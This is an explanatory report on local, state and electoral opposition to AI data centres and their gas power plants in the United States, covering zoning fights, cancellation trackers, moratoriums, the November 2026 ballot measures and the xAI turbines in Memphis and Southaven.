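# Protests against AI data centres, power plants, mines and companies, and whether they reduce or increase risk

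## The buildings, power and materials behind AI, and who approves them

Protests against AI infrastructure are campaigns to stop, delay or put conditions on the data centres, power plants and mines that AI depends on. A data centre is a building full of computers that train or run AI models or do other computing. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, usually drawing tens of megawatts or more. Since 2023, residents, campaign groups and legislators have fought such projects in council chambers, permit hearings and courts, and smaller groups have protested against AI companies. People disagree about whether this opposition makes anyone safer, partly because they mean different things by "risk".

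An AI data centre needs land, chips, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. It therefore depends on power stations, chip factories, and mines for copper and other metals. In the United States, where most of the largest sites are, no single body approves all of this. Ungovr's *United States*, an unofficial guide to data centre law, lists no federal statute that creates a permit specifically for data centres. Federal law applies to particular effects, such as air pollution or damage to wetlands, while states and localities decide where the building goes.

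### One site, from land to operation

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, a small town in St. Joseph County, Indiana, is probably the largest AI data centre now running. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them.

Indiana Public Media (2024) reported that county officials began talking to Amazon in spring 2023 about land in an industrial area just east of the town. General Motors and Samsung had already committed to a battery plant nearby, and Amazon benefited from the utility planning for it. Buyers can stay anonymous at this stage. A shell company called Razor5 bought farmland near Mishawaka, in the same county, for a different data centre. According to Data Center Dynamics, the county council voted 8–1 to rezone almost 640 acres from agricultural to industrial use before anyone had confirmed who the real customer was.

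That vote was on a rezoning, the kind of decision over which local people usually have most power. SELC, an environmental law group that campaigns on the issue, describes zoning as the best and sometimes the only tool a community has. If the existing rules permit a data centre "by right", the project goes ahead without a public hearing or discretionary review, as the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025) explains. If they make it a "conditional use", a board normally holds a hearing and can attach conditions or refuse the project. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* urges local governments to classify data centres as conditional uses for this reason.

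In March 2026 the developer Sabey won approval for a $4 billion data centre in Indianapolis by asking only for variances, which are exceptions to particular zoning rules. Because Sabey had not filed a full rezoning petition, the district's councillor could not bring the decision before the city-county council. A residents' leader said this was deliberate, according to WBAA's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026).

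A county can also refuse tax breaks, which makes a site more expensive without forbidding construction. In St. Joseph County, all three responsible bodies approved tax breaks that the county's development director estimated would save Amazon about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. In return, Amazon agreed to a $143 million community payment, and one commissioner told Data Center Dynamics that he expected over $20 million a year in tax, a little under a quarter of the county's budget. Opponents can also challenge tax breaks in court. Fox Chicago's *We want transparency before approvals happen* reported that a resident of Hobart, Indiana, has sued the city over the abatement for another Amazon project, arguing that the land does not meet the legal definition of an "economic revitalization area".

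Water permits come from a different set of officials. At New Carlisle, Amazon needs approval from the US Army Corps of Engineers to fill federally protected wetlands. Amazon first asked to fill nearly ten acres, but the Corps wanted a less damaging plan, and Amazon now proposes to fill about five acres and create about ten acres of new wetland. That permit was still under review in October 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits* (2026), though the campus had by then been running for over a year. Earlier, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (IDEM) had cited Amazon for damaging wetlands without authorization and told it to stop work in state waters, as ABC57's *Amazon data center in New Carlisle cited by IDEM for impacting wetlands* reported. Water regulators can therefore get a plan changed and halt part of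 the work while the rest of the campus opens.

Many sites need no federal permit under the Clean Water Act. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling narrowed the law, and Indiana Public Media counts five data centre developments in Indiana that needed no federal permit as a result. An environmental lawyer it quotes thinks the state will almost certainly grant a permit when a developer applies. If a project does need a federal water permit, it also needs certification from the state, which may refuse or add conditions. The National Law Review's *Washington Court Requires Explicit Leakage Monitoring in CWA § 401 Certification* describes this process for a hydropower scheme. In Utah, the public has 20 days to protest against a water-right application, according to the Utah Legislature.

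The air permit at New Carlisle mostly concerns the diesel generators that power the campus if the grid fails. Amazon told ABC57's *The Real Story* that it had applied for 911 of them across two campuses and that they run for about ten hours a year on average. IDEM can grant or deny the permit, and opponents can appeal, but its *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) told residents that the agency had no authority over zoning, odour or noise. In June 2026 IDEM found that Amazon had installed two generators more powerful than its permit allowed, and WVPE (2026) reported that the agency would take no legal action. IDEM's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) shows that by September Amazon was applying for two more. None of this has stopped the project. A state can do more if its leaders choose. New York's governor has paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts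 and above for up to a year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes this as the first statewide moratorium, meaning a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction.

The local utility then connects the site to the grid, on terms that a state regulator approves. In February 2025, Indiana's regulator approved terms for new Indiana Michigan Power customers that want at least 70 megawatts, under a settlement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had joined. Utility Dive reports that the utility expected its peak load in the state to rise from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000 by 2030. The utility said the terms would keep the cost of grid upgrades off other customers' bills, though the settlement left the method of dividing costs to later cases.

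Utilities can also delay data centres. AEP Ohio stopped connecting new ones, and PUCO, Ohio's utility regulator, later ordered it to lift the halt and create a special tariff for them. Doubts about power supply can also end a project that no one has refused. In August 2026 a developer dropped a $6 billion, 1,000-megawatt project in Christian County, Illinois. The county board's president told Olsen (2026, *Data center developer abandons plans for Christian County*) that the company was worried about its planned power supplier, a gas project that did not yet exist.

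By October 2025, New Carlisle had seven buildings holding nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported plans for 23 more buildings. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Many AI data centres remove it with liquid and water, but Amazon cools many of its facilities, including those in St. Joseph County, with outside air for most of the year. The company had hired about 1,000 people there by June 2026, about 800 of them from the surrounding region, according to WVPE's *Amazon touts jobs as public continues to sour on data centers* (2026). The original planning documents listed far fewer permanent jobs, about 400.

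All this happened quickly. Amazon broke ground in October 2024, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres from satellite images and permits, estimates that the site had 398 megawatts of computing hardware by the following June. Approval alone can take much longer in Maryland. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) puts rezoning at 12 to 24 months, and the local steps would total four to six and a half years if none overlapped. The council is a trade body with an interest in quicker approvals, so its chart deserves some caution. Still, the gap helps explain why delay can hurt a developer nearly as much as refusal, since the chips in a finished building go out of date if it waits a year for power.

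### Training and inference

The computers in these buildings do two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces an AI model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody uses it.

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, now takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, works out that everybody on Earth, doing one calculation a second, would need about 400 million years to do that many. Companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Failed experiments and abandoned models use several times as much compute (the amount of computation available) as the final training run. A single answer from a chatbot needs something like 100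 trillion calculations, a trillionth of the training run. A 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds.

Training favours a few big sites because the chips work together on one model. They have to exchange updates to the model constantly, and slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Epoch AI therefore treats the capacity of a single site as helping companies train more capable models. Inference, or running the trained model to answer users, is much easier to spread across sites. Each user's question can be processed separately, so any data centre with enough chips to hold a copy of the model can answer it, and a company that loses one data centre can send the work to another.

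New Carlisle does both jobs, so the line between them is not strict. It belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the project as spread over three states, whereas most large clusters sit in one building or close together. Ostrovsky expects companies to link distant data centres by fibre-optic cable when no single power supply is big enough. A county that refuses a training site may therefore make training harder without preventing it.

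### The scale of the build-out

The industry measures data centres by power. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI, now SpaceXAI) built Colossus 2.

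Those figures are for "IT power", the power that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other equipment add roughly a fifth at a site like Amazon's. The figures are also estimates, which Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

The sites with the largest planned capacity are bigger again:

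| Site | Projected IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together these five would have about 9.1 gigawatts, more than the roughly 7 that the largest US power plant can generate. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of US economic output before the boom to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

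Data centres of all kinds use only around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places, so they can still cause serious local shortages. Ostrovsky estimates that AI alone accounts for a few percent of US consumption. If the trend holds to the end of the decade, US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025. That is far from certain, since it assumes that power plants, permits and money all keep up.

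### Three senses of risk

Local harm is damage to people near a site, such as noise, dirty air, water shortages or higher bills. In Memphis, Tennessee, for example, researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near the Colossus 1 data centre after its owner installed gas turbines.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, whether through misuse or through its own actions. For example, someone might use a powerful model to design a pathogen that kills millions. The risk depends on what the model can do and who controls it, and the data centre's location makes little difference to either.

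National resilience is a country's ability to keep essential services, defence and its economy working during a shock or under pressure. A country is less resilient if its hospitals and armed forces depend on computing abroad, because it could lose access to that computing in a conflict.

In late October 2026 commissioners in DeSoto County, Florida, voted on two successive nights against rezoning land for a complex of more than 15 data centres. The developer, DCIP Group, planned to run them on natural gas instead of drawing directly on the local grid. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026) reports that the county's planning director had received no operational details and that residents did not know how many turbines the project would need. The votes spared people near the site any noise and pollution from the project, but without those details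 nobody can say how much there would have been.

If the company relocated the project, building the same capacity in another county, that county would get the turbines. Total local harm would rise, even as DeSoto's fell, if more people lived close to the new site or its officials asked for weaker pollution controls. The chips could train and run the same models, only later, so catastrophic AI risk would change little unless somebody used the delay to make AI safer. Resilience could suffer even if local harm fell. A replacement site far from houses might connect to the public grid instead of burning its own gas, and if that grid were already short of power, less would be left for hospitals and homes in a heatwave.

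## Data centre fights, bans and votes

Refusals like DeSoto County's used to be rare. Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service that tracks local disputes over energy and data centre projects, recorded two US data centre cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that local opposition had ended at least $260 billion of planned investment in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it between July and September.

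Other trackers give quite different totals. All of them cover only the United States, and they mostly disagree because they count different things.

### Counting blocked, delayed and cancelled projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It counts a project as blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. Later totals usually combine the two.

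| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 2025 value comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, and the number of projects it covers comes from Fortune (2026). For early 2026, the projects and their value come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report, and the rise in groups comes from Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). Bloomberg reported the figures in the last row, followed by Tom's Hardware in *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The Tom's Hardware headline left out the words "or delayed", which makes the total sound more final than it is.

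Adding these rows together could count some projects twice. The top two rows both include the first three months of 2025, and a project that stalled in February 2026 and collapsed in May could appear in both of the bottom two. Data Center Watch's data are also slightly inconsistent. It gives the 2025 total as $152 billion in one paragraph and $156 billion in another, and its first report includes an Oregon project that ended in July 2023, ten months before the stated period began.

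Part of the growth in the number of groups may come from looking in more places. Data Center Watch found the original 142 groups by searching 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had large projects planned, while its later counts cover 49 states. The number of groups doubled in early 2026 but hardly changed in the following quarter, and the value of disrupted projects fell by nearly half.

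Data Center Watch relies on public material such as local news, legal filings and social media. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, notes that the project uses both language models and human analysts to compile this material, and that 10a Labs, which runs the project, does research for AI companies. A firm that sells advice on risk has some reason to overstate the risk. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher, says the project is separate from the company's main work and that no client pays for it (*New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, Mother Jones, 2025, reprinted from WIRED). Vila also acknowledges that more construction may lead to more disputes, and that press coverage may encourage them.

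Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, so its figures are, as expected, lower than Data Center Watch's for the same periods. It found 25 cancellations in 2025, while Data Center Watch found 48 projects blocked or delayed. For the first half of 2026, Heatmap Pro's figures imply about $130 billion cancelled, while Data Center Watch's two quarters add up to at most $198 billion blocked or delayed.

Relae, another firm that tracks cancellations, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's dollar figure for the same quarter is twice as high. A few huge projects probably explain much of the gap, since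 including or missing one can change a quarterly total by tens of billions of dollars. The number of projects is therefore a steadier measure than their value, although it counts a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus.

The dollar figures could also be too low or too high. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap thinks its total is too low. The total also leaves out some of the projects stalled by statewide pauses in Texas and New York, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). But an announced investment is only a plan, and some of the projects that residents take credit for stopping might have failed anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm, that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due worldwide in 2026 had been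 announced but showed no signs of construction. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew a 250-megawatt project after petitions and protests. Natelli blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Both the opposition and the zoning changes could have been causes, because pressure from residents can lead officials to change the rules, but people compiling a database have to pick one. Data Center Watch warns against attributing delays to opposition alone.

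Meanwhile, the industry kept building. In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described cancellations and moratoriums as real but only part of what was happening. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. The cancellations do not mean that opposition has removed a third of that spending, because a cancelled project's value covers several years and the company can often spend the money at another site.

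### What happened to the first blocked projects

Data Center Watch's first report describes its cases one by one, so readers can check what "blocked" meant in practice. The largest by far was a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, two cities near Phoenix, Arizona. Nearby residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources, and pressed officials to refuse the rezoning that the developer, Tract, needed. Tract withdrew in May 2024.

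Three months later Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport. This time it had talked to the authorities first and had the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different nearby location as a separate project, so it still counts the original $14 billion project as blocked. That $14 billion is nearly four-fifths of the total value the report lists as blocked.

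Opponents kept those buildings away from the people beside the original site, but the case is weak evidence that opposition reduced the amount of computing in Arizona. It mostly shows that the developer learned to choose a less contentious site and secure political support before announcing its plans.

DC Blox, another developer, withdrew a $500 million proposal in Henrico County, Virginia, in November 2024. It returned to the same site in February 2025 with a single-storey building about a third of the size, further from houses and on land that needed no rezoning. Opponents got a smaller and better-placed data centre. Excluding Tract and DC Blox, blocked projects worth about $3.3 billion had not reappeared in any form by the time of the report.

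The projects that were stopped and not later revived were in smaller places where officials had turned against them or seemed likely to. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought a $1.5 billion proposal, and the city responded by removing data centres from its zoning code. In Chesterton, Indiana, the developer of a $1.3 billion project withdrew after residents packed public forums and the town council began to have doubts about its scale and location. In Fauquier County, Virginia, a developer withdrew shortly before a planning hearing.

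The delayed column is even more mixed. More than half of its value came from the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $24.7 billion plan that already had its rezoning. Opponents had filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, but the plaintiffs appealed, so the developers could still lose their permission to build. Three other delayed projects had also won important votes. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved one by 3–2, but it still needed a new substation and power lines, which residents could also fight. Fort Worth's city council overruled the city's zoning commission to approve another. A "delayed" project can therefore be close to cancellation or close to construction, and the total does not distinguish between them.

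The mayor of Menomonie, Wisconsin, a city of about 17,000 people, stopped a $1.6 billion data centre after protests. In January 2026 the council passed new zoning rules that force any developer to apply again. This put the project on hold without formally cancelling it, according to UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*, which summarises a Guardian report.

Developers now seem to lose a larger share of these fights. According to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations among nearly 100 contested projects in 2025, and about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. If both figures use the same definition of a contested project, the cancellation rate roughly doubled.

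### How opponents organise

Most campaigns begin with a few neighbours and one proposed building. Data Center Watch says these grassroots groups have no legal structure and little money. They recruit through social media and word of mouth, then write letters and speak at council meetings. Their main advantage is that they vote in the small elections that choose the officials who decide whether to approve the building.

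Menomonie's residents began protesting late because they did not know about the project. Two city officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer in February 2024. That April the council widened its definition of warehousing to include storing and processing digital data, which cleared the way for a data centre. It is unclear whether council members knew of the plan at the time. In March 2025 the council approved a preliminary agreement in a closed meeting. Residents found out that summer, when a vote on annexing the land came before the council, and they responded with protests and many appeals to officials. The mayor later said signing the non-disclosure agreements had been a mistake.

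Secrecy of this kind helps a developer buy land cheaply and keep its plans from competitors. It also gives opponents a second grievance, which people can share even if they have no view about data centres. In some places people now organise before there is anything to oppose, and Data Center Watch found cases in early 2026 where a rumour was enough to prompt them.

Virginia's groups were among the first to form a coalition. In 2023, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County and the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Sierra Club and the National Parks Conservation Association formed the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. One of the founders said in Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025) that they needed a clearing house for information. A group facing its first rezoning hearing can learn from people who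 have already sat through several. Established organisations also have staff who can lobby and lawyers who can sue, which matters most after a council has approved a project.

The movement has since spread beyond the places where it began. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups that opposes unrestricted data centre construction. Over one weekend in July 2026, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware. *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which Mother Jones reprinted from the news outlet Capital B, traces much of the national opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged Musk's data centre there. Virginia's coalition predates the Memphis campaign, so the movement probably has more than one origin.

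Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that national opposition groups receive money from Chinese entities. Rogelberg reports that experts see little evidence for this and regard the opposition as organic. Hundreds of small groups have each formed to oppose a nearby site, which fits the experts' account better than O'Leary's.

Opponents have had some of their clearest successes by replacing officials who supported data centres. In June 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had backed an Amazon proposal. Newly elected officials may also revisit projects that have already been approved. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project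 in December 2023, but a few months later a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the deal and began to consider whether to turn more than 500 acres back into farmland.

Data centres were also an issue in a statewide election in Georgia in November 2025, when Peter Hubbard won a seat on the commission that regulates the state's main electric utility. The election gave Democrats their first wins in statewide elections for state office in nearly two decades. Hubbard told WIRED that voters raised affordability most often, with data centres a very close second. The two concerns are hard to separate when people blame data centres for their power bills.

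### Local bans and their limits

A moratorium gives officials time to write rules before they have to decide on an application. Until recently most places adopted one only after a developer turned up. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes a newer habit of acting first:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new data centres for 18 months in June 2026, the first pre-emptive moratorium in the state.
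- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, across the border in Minnesota.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

None of these bans stopped a known project, so they add nothing to the totals of blocked investment. Their effect depends on whether a developer would otherwise have built there. Superior's moratorium does not apply to Google's plan in Hermantown, but it removes one place Google might move to if Hermantown refuses. Enough such bans would make relocation harder across a whole region, though a few scattered in places with little spare power or water would hardly matter.

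Lawsuits, or the threat of them, can also end local bans. Hill County was among the first counties in Texas to ban data centre development in its rural areas. The ban was meant to last one year, but the county rescinded it after a developer sued, as TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported. Developers in such cases mostly argue that local leaders lack the power to decide how and where data centres are built. Even if a small county thinks it might win, it has to consider the cost of fighting a company with far more money.

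Hill County and Peculiar both tried to keep data centres out, but Peculiar did it by changing an existing zoning code, which cities ordinarily have the power to do. Opponents who win a vote may still lose if the officials used a power that state law does not clearly give them.

Local opposition may not stop a data centre, even when it is clear. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. Vila expects more of these disputes to move from town halls to the courts, with both sides hiring lawyers. TechRadar mentions reports that private intelligence firms are selling dossiers on data centre critics to help companies deal with the movement.

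### Statewide pauses and a national proposal

State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and the proposals came from members of both parties. Most such proposals fail. Oklahoma's did, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose a moratorium, according to Data Center Watch.

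New York went further, and by mid-June its legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres. The governor's pause has a 50-megawatt threshold, which exempts smaller data centres but covers any close to the size of an AI training site. The state intends to write rules during the pause, so it may end with conditions that developers can accept.

Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged data centres to come, but in the summer of 2026 he ordered a pause while the state audits their effects on communities, water and the power grid. TechRadar reports that he halted construction of around 1,800 data centres, but Data Center Watch reports that he paused their connection to the grid. If the order covers only grid connections, developers with their own gas turbines could probably carry on, and the order might push more developers to generate their own power.

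Both pauses could affect far more capacity than any single county's refusal, but they are temporary. If they end on schedule, they will mostly delay construction. The count of 1,800 may overstate how many projects would go ahead, since developers often request power for sites they never build.

There is no federal moratorium. Planetizen, a planning news site, reported in November 2026 that some leading House Democrats were urging one, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides how bills reach the House floor. President Trump firmly opposes the idea. He has vowed to make the country the "AI capital of the world" and said that communities which reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

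### The November 2026 ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* listed 45 measures the morning after, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cited research that found 44 approvals. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted at least 50 measures over the whole year, and that 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November went against the industry. The trackers probably defined "data centre measure" differently, but they agree that the industry won only once.

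That win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, including data centres of 100 megawatts. Ohio had about half of all the measures, and the industry won none of them.

Some headlines described the results as a wave of bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has one announcing that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but these were town, city and county votes, and the article itself identifies only about six outright bans. The measures varied a lot:

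| Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Outright ban | Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, with 76% and 77% in favour |
| Long ban on the thirstiest sites | A Kansas measure that bars data centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years |
| Cap on power | Limits typically set at 25 megawatts, mostly in the Midwest |
| Short pause | Some measures last only 180 days |
| Public consent | Officials must get voters' approval before a project goes ahead |

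A 25-megawatt cap would rule out any modern AI campus, since the computing hardware alone at New Carlisle already needs about forty times as much power. The cap would in effect ban frontier training but still allow a small data centre for a hospital or a bank. A 180-day pause may barely delay a developer who would have to wait longer than that for a power connection anyway.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The roughly 205,000 people who voted for restrictions are a tiny part of the national electorate, and they lived in places where someone had cared enough to get a measure on the ballot. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives. A margin this large would be less likely in a random selection of towns, though national polls also show most Americans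 opposed to a data centre near their home.

The industry lost despite its spending. Mother Jones cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1. The group has an obvious interest in making the gap look large, but the results would be striking even if it were much smaller.

The new limits will often not apply to the projects that prompted them. Many states protect "vested rights", which let a developer who already has the necessary approvals build under the old rules. National Law Review expects data centres with approvals and power to become more valuable, because new limits will shield them from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. Companies that built early could therefore benefit from restrictions that voters meant as a rebuke to the industry.

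Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom Brown's advertisements called "the face of data centers". In Texas Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising an immediate statewide moratorium, which would go further than Abbott's audit. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, and six for governor who backed moratoriums.

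It is much less clear that the issue won those elections. A list of winners is weak evidence without the number of similar candidates who lost, and Democrats were taking seats from Republicans in several states at once. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but voters can call an issue important without switching sides because of it. Before the election, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that candidates' positions on data centres consistently decide results. The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centres.

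## Opposition to power plants and mines

A developer that wins approval for a data centre still has to find electricity for it. Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that connecting 100 megawatts to the grid in Northern Virginia takes about seven years. An AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an industry estimate in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, the developer of a 100-megawatt site would forgo at least $7 billion while waiting, so developers will pay a lot to get power sooner.

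Many data centres now burn gas on site. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans a $24 billion gas plant and computing site at Starbase, Texas, which could let it skip a years-long wait to connect to the state's main grid, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans $24 billion gas power plant, data center project in Texas*. The White House encourages this practice, and in March 2026 it asked AI companies to pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need.

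On-site generation shifts people's objections from electricity bills to air pollution. A data centre on the public grid can raise bills if the utility spreads the cost of new plants and lines across all its customers. A developer with its own gas plant avoids most of that increase, but the plant emits nitrogen oxides beside the data centre, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The burden may therefore fall on a few thousand neighbours instead of being shared across a whole region.

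Neighbours of off-grid plants may also get less say in whether they are built. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports that local authorities often approve these plants within weeks or months, without the years of studies and hearings that grid-connected plants typically need.

It is unclear how much time this saves across the industry. Helen Kou of BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, told Latitude Media that data centres still take as long as before to go from early plans to operation, despite new ways of powering them. Developers mostly blamed local hurdles such as permits and grid connections. Those are national trends, however, and on-site gas clearly did save time in Memphis.

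### The Memphis turbines

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. Musk has said the company was told a new building could take up to two years, so it looked for an empty factory and found one in South Memphis. The nearby neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industry around them.

xAI ran gas turbines there without an air permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC then flew over the site and found 35. None had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require, as Wittenberg (2025), in *How come I can’t breathe?*, reported.

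The Southern Environmental Law Center threatened to sue, and the county health department approved 15 of xAI's turbines. xAI removed the other 20, so opponents had got rid of more than half the turbines at the site and made the company get permits for the rest.

An SELC attorney told Scientific American that similar machines began to appear across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at around the same time. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* treats this as a move to a place with weaker protections, where the pollution still reaches the same people. That is only partly convincing, because xAI was already building the much larger Colossus 2 and would have needed far more power nearby even if nobody in Memphis had complained.

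Researchers disagree about how much the Memphis turbines worsened the air. At TIME's request, a team at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3%, but peak levels rose by 79% beside the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood. Other researchers, in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, found that the turbines had not measurably worsened the air in surrounding neighbourhoods. Both could be right, because most of the increase TIME reported was in peaks next to the site. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes.

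### The Southaven power plant

The turbines in Southaven supply Colossus 2, about a mile away in Memphis. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that turbines on trailers counted as "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if each stayed for a year or less. xAI then assembled what may be the country's largest off-grid gas plant for a data centre.

In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 37 on site by 14 April, when the NAACP sued, and 69 by mid-July. The 69 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to that of the state's largest power plants. The lawsuit evidently did not discourage xAI, which added 32 turbines after the NAACP filed it.

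The company also wanted a permanent plant of 41 turbines with about 1,200 megawatts of capacity. More than 300 people came to the state's only public hearing, and every speaker opposed the plan. Regulators approved it three weeks later, in March 2026. They did so in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven, on an election day, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Environmental groups are challenging that permit too.

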